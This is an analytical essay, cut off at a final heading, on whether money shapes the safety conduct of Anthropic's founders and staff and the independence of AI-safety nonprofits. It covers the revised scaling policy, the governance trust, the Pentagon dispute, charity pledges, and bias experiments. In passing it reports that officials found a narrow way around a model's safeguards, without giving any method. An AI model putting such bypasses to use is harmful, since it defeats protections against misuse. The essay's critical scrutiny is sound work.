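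Anthropic had a milder version of the same practice. In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign secret promises not to criticise it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed that the company's standard severance agreements had included such a promise. He said the promise conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had begun removing the terms, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

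A departing OpenAI employee who refused to sign risked losing pay she had already earned, whereas one leaving Anthropic would lose an extra payment. But Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI over safety, still adopted a term that could have kept their own staff from warning the public. McCandlish wrote that the company had started removing the terms in June, shortly after the OpenAI scandal and before Habryka's post. Anthropic may have recognized its own mistake after seeing OpenAI's, or it may have seen how much the mistake could hurt the company. Jacob Coxon was free to attack the company when he resigned in 2026.

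### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more expensive promise in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of the company's responsible scaling policy, which said its safety levels "implicitly" required it to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The pause was supposed to apply whatever its competitors did, and many people in the AI safety movement treated it as the main difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

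The policy did cost the company money. In May 2025 Anthropic used its third level of safeguards for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. These safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block requests about biological weapons. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that for some models the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. That is a real expense for a company that spends billions on computing, and customers don't pay extra to cover it.

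But Anthropic had also adjusted the policy to suit the release. A revision that took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, no longer required the protections against theft to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The company could argue that stopping them had been too ambitious a target for that level, but this would be easier to believe if Anthropic had said so a year earlier, when no product was waiting for release.

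On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk, some of which outsiders review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the same outline. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise therefore doesn't apply when competition is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

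Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had overseen the policy, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure. In the announcement, Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could meet some of the highest standards alone, such as protecting a model against theft by a determined state.

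Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also wanted to remove an incentive for Anthropic not to declare that a model had reached a higher level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old rules, such a declaration would have required Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards, or even stop. If Anthropic can report a danger without having to stop, it may report it sooner.

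This is a good argument about incentives, but it is awkward for Anthropic because making it means conceding that money might have distorted the company's judgement of its own models, as its critics had been saying. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let an independent body decide when a model had reached the threshold, just as airlines have doctors check whether pilots are fit to fly. Karnofsky would presumably answer that the pause would still have let less careful companies take the lead.

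Habryka was among those who objected. In the comments on Karnofsky's explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees denied that the company had ever promised not to push AI capabilities forward. They told him that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. The critic exempted Karnofsky from this criticism, since his position had seemed clear and consistent. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

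Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who now considers the commitments a mistake, was not at Anthropic when it made them. He therefore broke no promise of his own. But he is married to Anthropic's president, so few people had more to gain from the change. His reasons may still be good, and readers can check most of them, but Anthropic would have been wise to give the job to somebody else.

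The critics' complaint is about trust as much as policy. Researchers took jobs at Anthropic, and campaigners held back from attacking it, partly because of this promise. The promise was worth much less than they thought if the company could withdraw it once keeping it looked expensive. Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy, but people usually expect a company to revise the details of such a promise and keep its core.

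Kaplan's reason also applied in 2023. Google and OpenAI were already racing when Anthropic made the promise, so it must have considered what would happen if it paused and they did not. The amount Anthropic could lose by pausing had changed far more. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and at $380 billion in February 2026, and by then Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the next level. Its best reply is that it had expected other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, which would have made a lone pause unnecessary. That hope was reasonable in 2023 but was not fulfilled.

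The change is therefore strong evidence for the structural charge. Firstpost reports that Anthropic itself blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, which comes close to saying that a careful company can't afford to keep such a promise. There is also weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because the company gave up its most expensive commitment shortly before it might have had to honour it. There is little sign of insincerity. Employees who urged a critic to hold them to the policy probably believed in it, and a company that had always planned to break its word would not have needed to announce the change.

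Anthropic's August risk report has been the one useful test of the new system so far. It went to outside reviewers, and evaluators at METR publicly disagreed with part of it. That is more outside criticism than the old policy guaranteed. But the disagreement did not require Anthropic to do anything, whereas under the old policy a finding that it had crossed a threshold would, at least in theory, have forced it to act.

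### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders foresaw that investors might push the company to put profit first, and in 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a defence. Its small group of trustees own no Anthropic shares, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays the trustees nothing but lets them elect a share of the company's directors that rises in stages to a majority. The company must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 for a government job.

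The idea is that directors who don't owe their seats to shareholders are freer to displease them. Suppose a new model looks dangerous and a delay would cost $5 billion. Directors chosen by investors might fear losing their seats if they voted to wait, while those chosen by the trust would answer to people who lose nothing from the delay. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

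Critics doubted that the trust had much power in practice. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, pointed to Anthropic's statement that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not said how large, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a few big investors could do it. The company described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but investors would also want that power if the trustees blocked something profitable.

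The founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on most matters, which makes a revolt by outside investors less likely. If the same votes count when shareholders change the trust's rules, outside investors cannot gather a large majority without the founders, while the founders would need only some of the other shareholders to join them. The trust would then protect the founders' original intentions well, but it would protect the public less if the founders' own judgement slipped.

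The trustees have also used their power slowly. They could have chosen most of the board by about the end of 2024, but their appointees did not form a majority until April 2026, two months after the company dropped its promise to pause. The trustees mostly chose executives with experience overseeing large businesses, including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, a drug company in a heavily regulated industry. Critics had hoped for at least one specialist in AI safety.

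Earlier versions of the scaling policy required the board to consult the trust before changing it, so the trustees either accepted the end of the pause or objected without effect. Neither would prove the trust useless, since trustees with no money at stake might have found Kaplan's argument convincing. But outsiders know of no occasion on which the trust has made Anthropic do something expensive that its founders opposed, so the trust has not yet publicly shown the independence it was designed to have.

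OpenAI's history shows why the design may not be enough. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors, most of whom held no shares, exercised their legal right to dismiss Altman because they no longer trusted him to be candid with them. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back in less than a week. Many of those employees had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the sale would probably not have gone ahead if the company had collapsed. Some surely backed Altman out of loyalty or because the board explained its decision so badly. Still, any trustee or director who considers dismissing Amodei will have to ask whether 5,000 employees with far more valuable shares would accept it.

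### The dispute with the Trump administration

On the day Anthropic dropped the pause, Amodei was in Washington resisting a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, and used Claude on its classified networks. Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally meant for companies tied to hostile states.

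Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would carry out his threat. Within hours, OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon. Altman said it had similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but later admitted that the timing had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and changed some of the terms. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in force in April. Sherwood News reported that the company was still fighting the blacklisting in June.

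Losing the contract was a small sacrifice. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so even the full $200 million was less than 1.5% of that. The designation was much more dangerous, because military contractors might stop using Claude and other customers might be scared away. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to give a high figure, because it wanted the court to step in, but Hegseth had made his threat publicly and Amodei knew the risk when he refused.

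Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and employees of Google and OpenAI signed letters supporting Anthropic's position. Recruits who shared that position had a new reason to prefer the company. By May private investors valued it at more than twice its February valuation, though the main cause was surely demand for its coding tools. Amodei could not have known that the public would take his side, so the later gains do little to weaken the refusal as evidence of his motives. But they do make it a poor guide to what Anthropic would do if a principle cost it money year after year.

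This counts against a simple form of the structural charge, in which founders always do what brings in the most money. It also shows that Anthropic doesn't always accept the argument that someone else will do it anyway. Amodei refused the Pentagon even though it could replace Claude with a competitor's model, which it then did. In the same week, the company said it made no sense to pause while competitors carried on. The two positions can be reconciled, because turning away one customer left Anthropic at the frontier, where it says its influence comes from, whereas a long pause would not. But in that case the company will make sacrifices for its principles only until they threaten its place in the race, and critics of the race are mostly worried about cases where those principles would require giving up that place.

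The subject of the dispute also limits what it can show. Amodei objected to how the government might use a model that Anthropic had already built. He said current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons but did not rule them out permanently, and he accepted nearly all other military uses. Someone could share his horror of mass surveillance without worrying about losing control of AI. People who do worry a great deal about that could still think the refusal did nothing to prevent it.

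Anthropic lost more business in June, when officials ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new Fable and Mythos models after finding what the company called a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic temporarily turned the models off for everyone. According to Sherwood News, the Wall Street Journal traced the order to talks between officials and Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Obeying an order reveals little about a company's motives. Anthropic's decision to limit the full version of Mythos to a small group of testing partners is better evidence, because it was voluntary and kept a product from paying customers. The decision also had a commercial side, since the partners included large companies and the restriction advertised the model's power.

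### The June 2026 call for a slowdown

In the same month, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro published their post in favour of a slowdown, which they expected Anthropic to join if its rivals verifiably did. This was an odd thing to publish when the company hoped to sell shares within months, because investors were paying for very fast growth and two of its senior people were saying that slower growth might be better.

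Anthropic's promise cost far less than an actual slowdown because the company did not have to act until every serious competitor did. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a year's slowdown would cost Anthropic $20 billion and that it thought there was a 5% chance its rivals would agree. The promise would then cost $1 billion on average. At a 0.5% chance, it would cost $100 million, and the resulting goodwill, recruits and influence over lawmakers could easily be worth that much. A founder who cared only about money might make the same offer if he was sure that nobody would accept. Musk, for example, signed the 2023 pause letter, which did not commit him to anything.

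Anthropic might even gain from an actual slowdown. It is near the front, and if every company slowed together, those behind would lose their chance to catch up. But it also needs fast-growing sales to pay for its huge purchases of computing power. The net effect would depend on the terms. A ban on training bigger models might suit a company with good products already on sale, but a limit on computing power would leave it paying for machines it couldn't use.

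The call is still some evidence of sincerity. A company that talked about catastrophe purely as marketing would have little reason to tell governments that a slowdown was desirable, because they might take it at its word. Amodei's later proposals for compulsory speed limits and outside inspection increase that risk, so they are stronger evidence. But the call does little to answer the structural criticism. Clark and Favaro feared that the least careful developers would catch up with anyone who waited, which is the same pressure that critics describe, and their post offered no way for Anthropic to resist it alone. Anthropic did wait alone once, when it held back the first Claude in 2022, but it had no customers to lose then.

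## Whether AI wealth leaves safety organisations free to criticise

Nonprofits do much of the outside checking of AI companies. They test models, compare companies' conduct with their promises and lobby for laws, and most of them rely on donations. Some of their largest donors invested early in Anthropic, and its founders and staff now plan to give away far more than anyone has ever spent on AI safety. A group that depends on this money, or hopes for it, may find it harder to say that Anthropic is doing harm.

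### What the founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. An Associated Press story published by AsiaOne values the pledged equity at $112 billion at the offer price. Coefficient Giving, the funder backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. At the offer price, the co-founders would keep an average of $4 billion each.

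The pledge would be hard to enforce. The founders have announced no deadline and no list of recipients, and American courts rarely enforce general promises to give to charity. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects people who got rich from AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

The founders could keep the pledge without giving up control of the company. According to Anthropic's prospectus, their 50.1% of the votes comes from a single special share with no claim on profits. They could probably give away most of their ordinary shares and still outvote everyone else on most matters, so a charity that took their money would have donors who still ran the company.

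Anthropic matches the shares its employees give to charity. For those who joined before about the middle of 2024, the company gives three shares for each one they donate, on up to half of their equity. For later recruits, it gives one for one. An early employee who donates 5,000 of their 10,000 shares therefore sends 20,000 to charity, worth $1.66 million at the offer price. Dario Amodei wrote in January that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this giving comes at a cost to shareholders. The matching shares carry no votes, so a charity can sell them but can't use them to oppose the directors.

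Employees who give through a donor-advised fund, a kind of charitable account, cannot take the gift back. But they can keep recommending which charities should get the money, and American law sets no deadline for paying it out. If an employee gives $1 million in 2027, safety groups could still be seeking her recommendation in 2040.

Most of these gifts have not happened yet. AsiaOne reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes a November filing that set out when more of the restricted shares may come onto the market. Insiders hold billions of them, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that such a large supply could lower the share price over the next year. Each $10 fall would reduce the value of the founders'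 pledge by about $13.5 billion.

### The company's own fund

In October, Anthropic made a separate promise to commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the offer price. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

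This makes the fund unusually sensitive to the company's success. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and Anthropic's value rose 50% to $2.25 trillion, the fund could own 7% of the company, or $157.5 billion. The money available to good causes would have more than doubled.

Anthropic will own the fund outright. It chose a limited liability company over a charity because a company can switch more easily between kinds of giving, such as grants to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. This choice also leaves Anthropic in control of the money, whereas a charity's directors would have had a legal duty to put the charity's purposes first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported a week after the announcement that the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided. Anthropic did rule out using the fund's shares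 for lobbying or political gifts, so groups that mainly lobby for AI laws will probably get little money from it.

### How much is meant for AI safety

Almost none of this money has a stated purpose, and the founders have not said how they will divide theirs. The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) says the fund will support nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact. Anthropic's example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, to which it had already committed $200 million. The company says its safety research has commercial value as well as public benefit, so it does that work in-house.

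Many employees will give to causes other than AI safety. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities for wild animals and other neglected causes preparing for a windfall, because many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes a great deal of money will go to fighting extreme poverty. According to the Treasury secretary, one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children.

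Even a small share would greatly increase funding for AI safety, though. One percent of the founders' pledge would be $1.12 billion, about 27 times what Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out in 2024. If donors put that 1% into an endowment and spent 5% of it a year, they would still give $56 million annually, more than Tallinn's fund gave in 2024.

### How a hoped-for gift could change what a group says

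Suppose a nonprofit with a budget of $3 million tests AI models and publishes the results. It thinks it has a 50% chance of getting $2 million from some Anthropic employees in the spring. In January it finds a serious flaw in Claude's safeguards. If publishing the finding would cut its chance of the gift to 30%, the gift's expected value would fall from $1 million to $600,000. The $400,000 difference might pay for two researchers.

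The gift would also shrink if the report lowered Anthropic's share price, but that hardly matters to the group. A 1% fall would cost it $10,000 on average. A law that halved the share price would cost it $500,000, but if the group's lobbying raised the chance of that law passing by only 1 percentage point, it would reduce the expected gift by $5,000. A safety group therefore has little financial reason to protect Anthropic's share price and a much stronger one to avoid annoying potential donors.

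The donors could influence the group without threatening anybody. Its director could soften a summary, delay publishing until after the grant decision, or investigate OpenAI first. None of these involves lying, and outsiders would struggle to spot them. She could also censor herself over a threat she had only imagined. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks have both said alarming things about AI in public while working at Anthropic, and colleagues who share their fears might reward a group for finding a flaw.

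Safety organisations that criticise AI companies could lose more than money. Outside evaluators need companies to let them study unreleased models, and small research groups swap staff and ideas with company safety teams. A group that took no money from Anthropic's shareholders could therefore still hesitate to offend the company.

One effective altruist described the wider problem in early 2026. Many effective altruists went to work at AI companies because they had decided that AI safety was among the most important causes. Some of those companies became enormously valuable, and their staff are now giving money back to the movement, including to organisations that evaluate the companies or lobby on how governments should regulate them. Nobody planned this, and each person may have acted in good faith. The writer compared it to Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a system in which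 everyone acts sensibly but together they produce a result nobody chose. The comparison is loose, as the writer admitted, because Alexander was mostly describing rivals trapped by competition, and effective altruists are trying to cooperate.

In response to the objection that donors always fund what they believe in, the writer argued that a group loses its independence once it can't risk publishing something that would seriously hurt its funders, even if it has nothing like that to publish now. This is reasonable, since such a group couldn't be relied on to report a serious problem if it found one. But it is hard to find out what a research group would do with a damaging result it doesn't have.

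The writer therefore made predictions for the next five years. If the worry is right, money from Anthropic shares should grow to more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on frontier AI should grow more slowly than the rest. If more than half of the money comes from outside the industry, and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic, the worry was mistaken. Anyone with good grant records could check the 40% figure. Slow growth among groups that want binding limits would be harder to interpret, because donors might honestly find their arguments weak. Anthropic has also tended to hire people who already agreed with its approach, so its staff might have neglected those groups even if they had owned no shares.

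### The donors AI safety already depends on

AI safety relied on very few donors long before Anthropic's employees had money to donate. In December 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, who give mainly through Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). Stephen McAleese added up grants from public records and estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Tallinn's fund was another large source. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021, so for several years most of the donated money in the field has come from people with a stake in one of the companies whose AI it was meant to make safe.

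AI wealth does not seem to have stopped the donors themselves from criticising AI companies. Tallinn says the training of new models should stop, and Moskovitz says every frontier company should slow down. It has not silenced everyone they support either. Oliver Habryka is among Anthropic's most persistent critics, and his organisation, Lightcone, has received a large part of its funding through Tallinn's fund.

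In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation stopped funding several kinds of work, including Lightcone's, and Lightcone had to look for money elsewhere. Moskovitz cited his reputation and the limits of his attention, reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Still, other groups could see that a single household might withdraw much of their income for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their work.

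The people who advise these donors have had ties to AI companies too. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Tallinn had recommended for Anthropic's board, sat on it until 2024 while leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy. He owed a duty to Anthropic as a director while deciding whether to fund groups that might lobby for laws against its interests. This was a conflict of interest, even if he judged every application fairly. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

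Having so few funders also affects how openly people argue. Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained in May 2026 that more and more AI safety work was happening in private documents and chat channels. He thought Coefficient Giving often seemed to see itself as the "steward" of the field and to expect everyone else to do as they were told. This is one person's impression, and some secrecy is sensible in work on dangerous technology. But if people discuss grants and strategy in private, outsiders can't tell whether someone dropped a criticism of Anthropic because it was wrong or because it was awkward.

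### Has anyone kept quiet?

The most direct claim that safety organisations have held back criticism comes from Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. He says that some organisations supported the statement in private but would not sign because they feared for their relationships or funding. He has not named any of them.

The claim is plausible, especially given the timing. When the statement appeared, Anthropic's staff had just become very rich on paper but could not yet give most of their money away. A group that signed would have publicly denounced the company months before its employees decided which charities to support.

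Nobody else can check Hendrycks's account of why some groups did not sign. He organised the statement, so he has a reason to prefer an explanation in which absent groups secretly agreed with him. He has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, although for a token salary and no shares. People who turn down an invitation often give the least offensive excuse, and blaming donors is kinder than calling the statement unfair. Some groups may have agreed that Anthropic was behaving badly but disliked the wording, or not wanted their name next to Guillaume Verdon's, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Others may have feared losing access to Anthropic's models or its researchers' help, which would fit Hendrycks's mention of relationships.

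It would be unfair to dismiss his claim just because he gives no names, because naming a group that kept quiet to protect its funding would put that funding at risk. He could still say how many groups there were, or ask a journalist to confirm their accounts without identifying them. Until somebody does, his claim is little more than a reason to investigate.

Many people paid from AI safety donations criticise Anthropic openly. The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, put its name to *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), although it has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, as did Nate Soares of MIRI. In July, before the listing, Tegmark criticised Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in Axios' *AI companies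 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) for working with the military, which AI companies had once broadly refused to do. METR's evaluators contradicted part of Anthropic's risk report in November, although they need the company's cooperation to do their work.

Two of these critics, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI, don't need donations from Anthropic's employees to pay next year's salaries. The Future of Life Institute got most of its fortune in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, whose gift was worth about $665 million at the time. MIRI is still spending money it raised that same year. Having money from elsewhere may leave groups free to criticise. It could also be that groups which want to stop the AI race would never have attracted donations from Anthropic's employees, and so have nothing to lose by speaking out.

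The open critics show that AI money has not silenced the whole movement. They are much weaker evidence about a new group with six months of savings and a grant application under review. If that group said nothing about Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was frightened, busy or satisfied with the company's conduct.

### Abraham Rowe's warning

Money can also change a movement without making anyone afraid. Abraham Rowe described this in his May 2026 essay, where he tested his own motives by imagining well-paid jobs without the pay. He had felt something similar about six months before FTX collapsed, when he drafted a post about Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for Congress with more than $10 million of support from Sam Bankman-Fried. Rowe thought one bad news story could ruin the movement's reputation. He later regretted not publishing the draft.

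By his account, applicants for money in those years had only needed to show they "had a pulse and sounded like an EA". In the spring of 2026, months before Anthropic's staff could give away most of their shares, he thought standards were slipping again. He heard about the coming money every day. People told him that moving to San Francisco would multiply his influence over the future by 10 to 1,000 times, and many people he knew were putting more effort into winning over Anthropic employees than into working out how to do good.

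Rowe said that Anthropic was not another FTX. He thought it was a legitimate company doing important work, that many of its staff were thoughtful and generous, and that the new money would probably do good overall. But he feared that the movement was slowly changing whom it admired and listened to. It used to respect people for making sacrifices and was starting to admire those close to money and power, and he wasn't sure he could resist this himself.

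One reader agreed it was getting harder to know whom to trust. He thought a growing number of people and organisations were pretending to care about effective altruism to get grants. Effective altruists had once treated frugal living as a sign of sincerity that was hard to fake, but it stopped working when the movement could afford good salaries. If he is right, the new money could weaken criticism by filling the movement with people who have no wish to criticise anyone rich, even though no donor discourages criticism.

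Other readers were less convinced. One thought the people Rowe worried about might disagree with him about what does the most good, and said it was better to debate particular projects than a general mood. Another had seen no concrete evidence for the claim about multiplying one's influence. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, pointed out that the FTX boom had not closed large funding gaps, even in work on pandemics and nuclear war. He thought thousands of well-qualified effective altruists probably still couldn't find a job in the movement, since each opening attracts about 30 to 300 applicants. Someone with several good offers, like Rowe, might easily overestimate how much money there is.

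Rowe wrote that he didn't know how well his feelings matched reality. He was describing one social circle, and he said little about whether safety groups were holding back criticism of Anthropic. The response to his essay is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading of it. Effective altruists voted it up heavily on their own forum, and several attacked Anthropic by name in the comments. One of them, Greg Colbourn, said he had stopped calling himself an effective altruist because the money and power in the movement were on Anthropic's side.

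### The case for taking the money

People who run safety groups can reply that without money from AI shareholders they would usually have no money, and that researchers who can't pay their rent won't publish independent criticism of Anthropic either. When Todd made his estimate in 2024, he argued that funding had not kept up with the growth of the field since ChatGPT.

Most donors with no stake in AI companies have not funded AI safety work, though they have had years to do so. Buterin is the main exception. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI, but they were mainly interested in its effects on jobs, education, democracy and culture. Governments have done more. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has had a budget of roughly £66 million a year. But a government that wants AI companies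 to invest in its country also has a conflict of interest, and it can't easily pay people to campaign against its policies.

Even a group that sometimes held back could do more good than one that closed. Suppose a research group would produce ten useful reports with Anthropic shareholders' money and none without it, but would suppress the one most damaging to Anthropic. The public would still gain nine reports. This is a strong argument for taking the money if the nine are about how to make AI systems safe, because every company can use them. It is weaker if the group's job is to compare AI companies. Readers would see nine reports on the failings of Anthropic's rivals, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no failings.

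So the danger depends on what a group does. A mathematician working on how to make AI systems honest has little to say about Anthropic's conduct, and could take its shareholders' money with little risk. The risk is much greater for an organisation that rates companies or drafts laws to restrain them. If Anthropic's employees paid for most of the technical research, donors such as Buterin could spend more of their money on these watchdogs, and the field might be both richer and freer to criticise. But that would take some coordination, because employees who admire a watchdog will be tempted to fund it themselves.

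## How far a financial stake bends judgement, and whether safeguards help

Critics of AI founders have relied mostly on journals, confessions and guesses, which can't show what the same person would have thought without the money. Experiments can get closer by assigning a financial stake at random and comparing the judgements of people with and without one. Their results suggest that even a trivial stake can bias sincere judgement. If so, safeguards that only reduce the money may leave much of the bias in place.

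### Reading the evidence from one side

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, ran experiments about a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Volunteers played the two parties and read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. They guessed what a judge had awarded on the same evidence, then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. The stakes were tiny. The driver started with $10, every $10,000 in the case was worth $1, and a guess within $5,000 of the judge's figure earned a $1 bonus (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

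Across the series, people playing the motorcyclist guessed that the judge had awarded almost twice as much, on average, as people playing the driver did, although both had read the same pages and could earn a reward for accuracy. The actual award was $30,560. In one experiment, some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others only afterwards. About 28% of the pairs who learned their roles first failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. People seem to find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to give up a fair estimate they have already made.

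Anyone who deliberately exaggerated would have lost the bonus, so this looks like motivated reasoning rather than lying. The effect of timing is also a reason to pay attention to what people wrote about AI before they had a stake in it. Matthew Barnett, for example, wrote about AI before he co-founded Mechanize.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. The two researchers considered the replication a success, but their statistical comparison with the original study favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The bias is probably real, but it may be smaller than the original experiment suggested.

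A stake in the outcome also seems to bias professionals' judgement. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to pick comparison districts that suited its case, though this could have been a bargaining tactic rather than a sincere view. Lawyers' predictions also favour their own side, but Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers choose which side to work for, so some may have believed in the case before they took it. Studies of AI company staff would have the same problem, since staff may have held their views before they joined.

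People's judgement may be biased even when they have no financial stake of their own. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), whose first experiment used participants from a major accounting firm, found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private opinions matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said.

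Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to correct the bias in 98 business students playing the lawsuit game. Some pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only 1 of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of the 26 pairs who made no list. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700 for pairs who made the list and $21,800 for the rest. Telling people about the bias, which the researchers had tried earlier, had no effect. The volunteers expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

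This was a small study, but it suggests that an AI researcher's saying he is well aware of motivated reasoning is little reassurance that he is objective. His being able to set out the best case against working for his company would be better evidence.

### Cheating for a partner or a charity

When people at AI companies profit, their colleagues usually do too, because they also own shares, and many plan to give much of the money away. Other experimenters have tested whether people lie more readily when someone else also gains.

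In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people in Germany roll dice in private. Player A rolled and reported a number, then player B saw the report, rolled, and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, up to €6. Honest pairs would match about 3.3 times in 20 rounds on average. The 20 pairs who played this version reported an average of 16.3 matches, compared with 11 for people who played both parts alone. Half of the B players reported a match in every round.

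In another version, player B earned €1 a round whether or not the reports matched, so a false match helped only player A. Those pairs still reported 8.3 matches. Removing B's stake cut the excess over the honest figure by about 60%, and B apparently reported the remaining false matches as a favour to A.

A Dutch team led by Jasper Wouda repeated the main version of the experiment in 2017 and found the same pattern, but weaker. FORRT's *The collaborative roots of corruption*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. In 2021 Margarita Leib and colleagues, including Weisel and Shalvi, pooled experiments of this kind, with almost 11,000 participants in total. They found that people lied more when the rewards were larger and when their partners lied.

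The most relevant variation for would-be donors is Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026), *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*. In it, 144 people, mostly students in Hungary, each played as B with a computer they took for a person. For half of them, a win also sent 300 forints, less than €1, to a charity they had chosen. Without the charity, the typical player reported three matches, as an honest player might. With the charity, the typical player reported four if the partner seemed honest and five if the partner seemed to cheat, and both charity groups reported more matches than chance could easily explain.

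The effect was modest, and playing with a charity differed clearly from playing without one only when the partner seemed to cheat. Still, the charity seemed to make people more comfortable cheating. The researchers think doing some good without giving anything up relieves the guilt.

Dice games measure deliberate lying by anonymous strangers, so they are mainly relevant to the charge that AI founders are insincere. Most critics assume the founders believe their own arguments, so the lawsuit experiments are closer to their criticism.

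### From a few euros to a fortune

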